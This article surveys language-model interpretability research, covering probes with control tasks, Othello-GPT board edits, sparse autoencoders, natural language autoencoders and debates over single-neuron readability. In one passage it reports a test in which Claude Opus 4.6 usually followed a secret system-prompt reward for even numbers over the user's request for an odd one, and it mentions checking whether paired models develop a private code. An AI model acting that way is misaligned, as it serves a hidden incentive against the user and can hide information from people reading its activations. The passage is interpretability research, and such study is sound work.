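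The question matters in practice because some systems save memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention so far. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could throw away tokens the model still needs. Their evidence is that raising the average weight on a whole category of tokens, in all heads at once, doesn't reliably improve small language models. Individual heads may still have weights that control something specific, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Testing such a head would require changing its weights alone and stating in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same. All the models in the study have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya caution against extending the results to frontier models or to models trained to follow instructions.

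## Reading information from internal activations

Attention weights determine how much of a vector a head moves, but not what the vector contains. To find out what it contains, researchers usually run a trained model on labelled text, keep its parameters fixed, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations at one layer. They measure the probe's accuracy on text not used to train it and compare this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

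Even a score far above that baseline may be due more to the probe than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could use the activations only to identify the word, then give the usual tag for that word, which it memorised during training.

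### Random labels as a control

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They took a task with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave every word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For two probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, the figures were:

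linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Which ELMo layer "represents" parts of speech better also depends on whether one measures accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

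Control tasks rest on the assumption that the activations contain nothing about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, and the activations contain information about the word. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the word is easy to read from the activations rather than that the probe is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang suggest the same explanation for the difference between ELMo's two layers.

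A control is more informative when researchers design it to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so they detected more than position. No choice of labels can show whether a model uses the information a probe detects.

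### Information the model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version of each network only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart, and another on an equally large sample of mixed pairs. They then trained probes to detect tense in new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For a recurrent network that averages its states, the probe scored 82.8 per cent when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent when it had been trained on mixed pairs. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four network designs and all three properties, the two scores never differed by more than 2.6 percentage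 points.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial, pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two tense scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and nearly equal. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Apparently, a network with spare capacity will retain information that training doesn't push it to discard.

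These networks were small, and none were transformers. A property that a task doesn't require might still affect a particular network's answers. Removing the property is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

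The results below are for BERT's last layer with every word visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal (%) | Words correct after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
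| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes found phrase boundaries with about 84 per cent accuracy, roughly 25 points above the baseline, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's own accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The errors were also the kind one would expect from losing part-of-speech information. In a version where BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy fell by 74 points on conjunctions but only 9 on nouns, and BERT replaced some function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

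Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT relies on grammatical dependencies, but their evidence is weak. They removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The same problem affects their main finding, a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and damage. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the correlation to about 0.58, but neither figure is reliable with only six properties. The phrase boundary result is still enough to refute the inference that if a probe can read a property, the model is using it for the task at hand.

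However, BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer. When words were hidden, removing phrase-boundary information in the middle layers did some harm. Removing part-of-speech information hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layer. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the property. But this removal method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also delete correlated properties.

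*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found a similar gap in human brains. Researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised the object. A probe can still serve as a practical detector, because that requires only a reliable signal.

### Othello-GPT

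The best early evidence that a sequence model both contains and uses a representation comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, such as C5 or D6, so working out a disc's current colour requires replaying all the flips.

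In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no board or rules, and each move was just one of 60 tokens. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unseen games was only 0.02 per cent.

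They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent when it read activations after the seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2 per cent when applied to a network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the board from the list of moves by itself.

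Next, Li and colleagues edited the board inside the model. To turn the disc on E6 from white to black, they calculated how each number in the activation *x* affected the probe's loss *L*, a measure of how far the probe's output was from the desired board. They then changed the activation in small steps of size α:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

They made this edit at the latest move, in a chosen layer and every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the unedited board. They did not change the list of moves in the input. If the model relied on this internal board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board, including moves that the actual game did not allow. As a baseline, Li and colleagues counted the errors in the model's original predictions when judged against the edited board.

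The edits changed the predicted moves to fit the new board, and Li and colleagues conclude that the internal board has a causal role. They claim this only for certain situations, but the result is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy. An edit designed to change the probe's output could easily have left the model's behaviour unchanged or damaged its predictions at random. The rules of Othello determine which moves become legal or illegal when E6 changes colour, so random damage would be unlikely to produce the right changes.

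The poor results of the linear probes had a simple cause. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board is linearly readable after all if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *p* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour is then

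c = p × m

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A black disc has *m* = 1 on black's turns and *m* = −1 on white's, so a direction that stores *m* can't separate the colours by itself. A linear probe can add *p* and *m* but cannot multiply them, whereas a hidden layer can approximate the product.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. The linear probes had failed because of the researchers' labels, not because the board was missing or stored in some complicated form. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

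In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that they could match the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that different models had closely similar features. This makes it unlikely that the internal board is a quirk of one network. Models can have similar features without using them, so the case for use still depends on the edits.

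### What philosophers require of a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state does not count as a representation just because it responds reliably to something and causes behaviour. The firing pin of a gun moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and it causes the shot, but calling it a representation of the trigger adds nothing to the explanation. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to say how it functions as one in the system, which Ramsey calls the job description challenge. A map meets the challenge because its layout corresponds to the land and a traveller uses that correspondence to find the way.

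In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions that are easier to test on language models. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes them, a pattern of activations represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information to perform the task. Harding also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property, because if correct representations explain why a system succeeds, incorrect ones should explain why it fails. A gun's firing pin doesn't meet this requirement, since it can jam but can't misrepresent the trigger.

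*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representing and misrepresenting explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representations doesn't need to include it. A test that does include it must also define what counts as a mistake. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, describes two possible standards. Under the first, a pattern is wrong if it misleads the system about what the task requires. The second depends on what format the rest of the system can use. If only linearly readable information is usable, then the errors of the best possible linear decoder count as misrepresentations.

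Othello-GPT shows why that choice matters. If the property is colour, the format standard implies that the model misrepresents about a fifth of the board. If the property is "mine" or "yours", most of those mistakes disappear, although the model hasn't changed. The task standard is more useful here because the rules of Othello determine which moves are illegal, regardless of the labels researchers use.

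Othello-GPT clearly meets the information condition, and the edits are good evidence of use. They also produce a kind of misrepresentation, since an edited model treats E6 as black when the moves in its input make that square white, and so makes wrong predictions. Errors that nobody induced would be better evidence, and the copy that Li and colleagues trained on championship games could supply them, because its top prediction is illegal 5.2 per cent of the time. If those illegal moves tend to be legal on the board that the probe reads from the same activations, a wrong internal board explains the errors; otherwise, they have some other source.

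The internal board also largely meets Ramsey's demand. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of squares, so the colour of E6 can matter to one move and not to another, depending on the discs between E6 and the square being played. Someone who treats the activations as a board can use the rules to predict the effect of an edit that nobody has tried, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the activations influence the output.

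### Words that Claude is ready to say

Ordinary text lacks the known state and fixed rules of Othello. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied production versions of Anthropic's Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to the activations at each layer would affect the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts, rather than training a probe on labels. Combining the result with the matrix that scores output tokens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider", immediately or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it averages.

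Gurnee and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" ranked highly even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

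The directions are defined by their effect on output words, so we would expect swapping "soccer" for "rugby" to change which sport the model names. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is more informative because the new answer is a number that the researchers did not insert. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of its depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction already contains some "6".

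They also split the model's activation pattern for each intermediate concept into a word part, built from at most 25 of these word directions, and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the word directions fixed, the figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent. Most of what an ordinary probe might pick up about the concept therefore had little independent effect on these answers.

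The clearest separation between reading and use came from passages in an unnamed language. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in four kinds of task, but swapping it for "French" changed the results of only two:

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
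| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Still detected |

Eight passages gave similar results. The model used information about the language to continue the text, but not through the word direction. The result was even clearer for character counts. The model continued a passage with regular line breaks and broke lines at about the right length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. So a concept can appear in the lens even when the model isn't using it there for the current task, and the model can use information that the lens doesn't show.

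Under Harding's conditions, the "Spanish" direction carries the information in all four tasks but meets the use condition in only two. Her definition allows for this because it makes representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* supports a general account without that restriction, but the restriction prevents a mistake here. Saying "Claude represents the language as 'Spanish'" without naming a task would wrongly suggest that changing the direction affects everything the model does with the language.

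Ramsey's demand is harder to assess because the results vary by concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as expected if several processes read one shared stand-in for the country. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or directions tied to single tokens may capture them badly. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

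The swaps also make the model wrong about the passage it is reading, so they meet the misrepresentation condition to the same extent as the edited Othello boards do. A stricter test would take questions that Claude gets wrong without intervention, check whether the lens shows a wrong intermediate concept, and see whether swapping in the right one corrects the answer.

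## Describing what neurons and learned features respond to

In labelling, a researcher picks a unit, either a single neuron or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and tries to find out what it responds to. With a probe, the researcher instead chooses a property first and looks for it in the activations. Labelling can therefore turn up things nobody thought to probe for, and a computer can do it for every unit in a model.

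### How a unit gets its label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and collected the passages on which each neuron was most active. They then showed GPT-4 some of these passages, with the activation at every token, and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. Finally, GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages, without seeing the real activations. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match (ignoring scale) and about 0 for a useless description.

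Suppose a neuron's description is "negation" and the passage is "The film was not good". GPT-4 uses the description to predict activations of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 for the five tokens, and the neuron's real activations are 0, 0, 0, 3.1 and 1.6. The correlation is 0.87, a high score, even though the description misses the neuron's response to "good". In 2023, only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL had a description that scored above 0.7. A description with a score of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation in a neuron's activity.

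A label scored on new text is more than a redescription, because it can turn out to be wrong. But the procedure depends heavily on which activations the labeller sees. According to *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B are active above a threshold on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens. That is 100,000 to 250,000 activations per neuron in a million tokens, so a labeller who reads the top 20 sees at most one in 5,000 of them. The strongest examples may all be about one topic and the weaker ones about another. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "God". Closer inspection might show that such a feature is also active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

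Different labellers can also disagree about the same unit. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, lists two automatic labels for one SAE feature in the language model Qwen3-32B. One is "tech product and industry news" and the other is headings or section titles. Both could fit if the examples that activated the feature most strongly were headlines from technology sites, but only under the second label would we expect the feature to respond to a chapter title in a cookbook.

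Even a perfect score would only show that the label predicts when the unit is active. A neuron affects the rest of the network by multiplying its activation by a fixed vector of output weights and adding the result to the residual stream. Its activation depends only on earlier computation, so setting all its output weights to zero would remove its effect on the network without changing its score. Two neurons that are both active on "not" could also have the same label even though one makes "bad" more likely as the next word and the other makes it less likely.

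Researchers can examine the output weights separately. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that uses no input text. It projects a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary and searches for directions that line up strongly with a few words and hardly at all with the rest. This describes what the weights are connected to, but researchers still have to run the model to learn how much those connections matter on a given input.

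A neuron can also matter to the output without responding to anything in particular. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced its preference for the right option. Setting all 12 to zero reduced this preference by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model apparently relied on a constant signal from these neurons that contained no detectable information about particular capitals.

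### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Labelling neurons works best when each one responds to one kind of thing. But neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that they were a serious obstacle to tracing circuits neuron by neuron, because nobody could say what such a neuron contributed.

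The usual explanation has been superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way is to treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane and point the five concepts in directions 72 degrees apart. A later layer checks for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. If only "dog" is present, at strength 1, the dot product is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only "dog".

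The scheme fails when certain concepts occur together. Suppose "dog" is at 0 degrees, "car" at 72 and "apple" at 144. An image with a dog and an apple gives the sum of their vectors, which points at 72 degrees and has a length of 0.62. The later layer then detects a car but not the dog or the apple. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time, so that such errors are rare. Superposition also makes both neurons polysemantic, because each has a nonzero activation for several of the five concepts.

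But a polysemantic neuron isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. A comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the neuron may respond to a single concept that the observer doesn't recognise. For example, if a direction tracked the entropy of a physical system, the inputs that activate it most strongly would look unrelated to a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that many of the underlying variables might not correspond to concepts that people can interpret, so features could be hard to label even if superposition is real.

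### How a sparse autoencoder works

If networks do store features as overlapping directions, SAEs should let researchers label the directions instead of the neurons. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the computation in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list *z*, with one number for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The function σ keeps these numbers from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The second step multiplies each number by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of *h*. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the dictionary had 16,384 features, and at most 64 could be active at once.

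Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α (z₁ + z₂ + … )

in the simplest version. The first term is the reconstruction error, which rewards the SAE for preserving as much of the activation vector as possible. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rewards it for using little total activation and so for relying on few features. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Other versions, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* largest numbers.

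Neither term rewards features for matching human concepts or for affecting the model's output. The sparsity term can favour the wrong features. Suppose the model uses two perpendicular directions, one for "negation" and one for "praise", and both have strength 1 on "not good". With one feature for each direction, the penalty is α × 2. A single feature halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about α × 1.41. If negation and praise occur together often enough, training will favour a dictionary with a "negated praise" feature, whether or not the model uses that combination as a unit.

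This also suggests why larger dictionaries contain different features, not just more of them. Where a small SAE has one negation feature, a larger one might have separate features for "never", "not" before adjectives and "not" before verbs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who found in 2025 that features do change with dictionary size and argue that SAE features are therefore not the basic units of the model's computation. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so whether a model "has a feature for negation" depends partly on that choice.

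### Whether the same features come back

A more direct check is to train several SAEs on the same activations and change only the random seed, which determines their starting parameters. Paulo and Belrose did this in 2025 and found that the SAEs could learn substantially different sets of features. This casts doubt on the claim that an SAE discovers what a model contains. Good labels don't remove that doubt, since even features from SAEs trained on random networks can get plausible labels.

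Gerasimov and colleagues ran the check on a larger scale by training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction whose cosine with it was at least 0.7, an angle of no more than about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few features were near this average. Many recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

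They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. Unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features), and their labels tended to describe the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the unstable labels and 32 per cent of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

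GPT-2's predictions also depended more on stable features than on those that failed to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Because unstable features are less active, they removed four times as many of them. Predictions still got only slightly worse, whereas removing the stable features did much more damage.

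The unstable features weren't just noise, however. Although the individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same subspace. An example with four dimensions shows how this can happen. One SAE might use the four axes as its features, while another uses

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½)

These are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and both sets can describe the same points. But the cosine between any feature in the first set and any in the second is 0.5 or −0.5, so none counts as a match. A researcher who compared the features one by one would conclude that the SAEs had found entirely different features.

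Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data for which they knew the true features. When these lay in a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. The result is less clear in GPT-2, where the unstable features had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses) of about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Identifying a subspace that large doesn't narrow down the possible features much. But we can still conclude that when a labelled feature fails to recur, the model may well have structure there, and the label describes one of several ways of dividing it up.

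How many features recur also depends on the SAE's settings, even for activations from the same model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used TopK SAEs trained on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once. The share fell to 56 per cent at 128 and close to zero at 256. The paper also describes a way to spot doubtful features with less computation. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. How often a feature was active scored only 0.61 by itself.

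Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to improve stability by pooling the features from several SAEs, removing duplicates and using those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This method makes the features more repeatable, but a feature can recur because the same training objective produces it each time. The "negated praise" feature would also recur if negation and praise occurred together often enough in the data.

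### Describing a whole activation in sentences

An SAE can describe an activation only as a mixture of features from a fixed dictionary, and someone then has to label those features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to replace both steps with ordinary prose. They start with two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, takes those paragraphs as input and outputs an estimate of the original vector.

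They train the two together, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructed vector is to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Before this training, they prepare both copies with summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. The fraction is 0.3 to 0.4 after this preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

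A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies might have developed a private code, for instance in the order of the points or the choice of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

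They also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information the activation should contain. For three versions of Claude, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, although some of the gains were small. The score for Opus 4.6 on a classification task rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions generally agreed with SAE features from the same activations, but this is a loose check because the descriptions were often much more specific than the features.

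The method's main weakness is that its descriptions often get specific details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. The training objective helps explain why. Deleting false claims from a description hurt the reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but false claims related to the topic still helped more than unrelated ones. The verbalizer therefore gets some reward for naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for general themes and trusting a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They could measure these errors only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that make the method interesting are about what the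 model was planning or suspecting, and these are harder to check.

Interventions provide some evidence on such claims. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time. In another test, the system prompt secretly rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit contained no odd number for the model to repeat.

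The descriptions also led to a discovery about the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such data. Their prediction could have failed, and anyone with the data could check it without using the method again.

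However, the reconstructor is a copy of the model's lower layers, where similar texts produce similar activations. The verbalizer could therefore do quite well by writing text that resembles the input, without identifying anything the model had computed from it. So good reconstruction is weaker evidence about the model's computation than the successful edits and the faulty training data.

### Cammarata's case for single neurons

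SAEs and natural language autoencoders are both based on the assumption that the network's own neurons are hard to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that this view, which he had helped to popularise, was largely mistaken. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The essay's main example is the cat-and-car neuron.

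Cammarata thinks 4e:55 responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old label gave no reason to expect any of this, so the new one is more informative if he didn't choose it to fit these same images. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. That leaves open whether it responds more to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V on its own. Scoring both labels on the same new images would help answer this.

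He calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*. As a neuron develops, it adds responses related to the ones it already has, and then others related to those. His example, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is a neuron in a language model that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would group concepts because they rarely occur together, regardless of their meaning, whereas recursive generalization groups them because the network treats them as similar. Someone labelling a neuron therefore has a chance of guessing its next response if they know how the earlier ones are related.

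In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In models like Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the output in opposite directions. A pole is presumably one of these signs. If so, a neuron that is positive on legal terms and negative on recipes counts as two poles with one job each, and the percentage of whole neurons with one job would be lower. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised a technical companion paper, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* described as still to come.

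The 90 per cent and the 1.7 per cent from 2023 measure different things, as thezvi warns, though many readers compared them. The earlier figure is the share of GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions passed a fixed score. The new one is for poles in a much larger and more recent model, and depends on a judgement about what counts as one main job. Hindustan Times gives a newer figure for GPT-2 XL itself. Cammarata now thinks about 70 per cent of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about 4 points either way. Most of the increase therefore came from better tools, a looser criterion or both. Running the new descriptions through the 2023 scoring procedure would show how much was due to each.

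Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the criterion too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata counts the "do it yourself" neuron as having one job with offshoots, but predicting its activity still requires knowing each offshoot. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, dividing a neuron's activations into clusters of meaning, such as expressions of cause and uses of prepositions, and labeling each cluster separately. Because the number of "meanings" depends on how finely one divides them, settling the dispute requires testing how well the labels predict the neuron's activity on new text, where a label that is too broad will predict activity that doesn't occur.

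Another danger is that a labeller determined to find a common theme will always find one. One control would be to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as coming from one neuron and count how often the labeller still reports one main job. If that happened half the time, the 90 per cent figure would mean very little.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The company has an interest in the outcome because it has more to offer if neural networks turn out to be readable. On the other hand, Cammarata is contradicting his own published work. People outside the company still need to check the audit, preferably with the neurons, labels and scoring rules made public.

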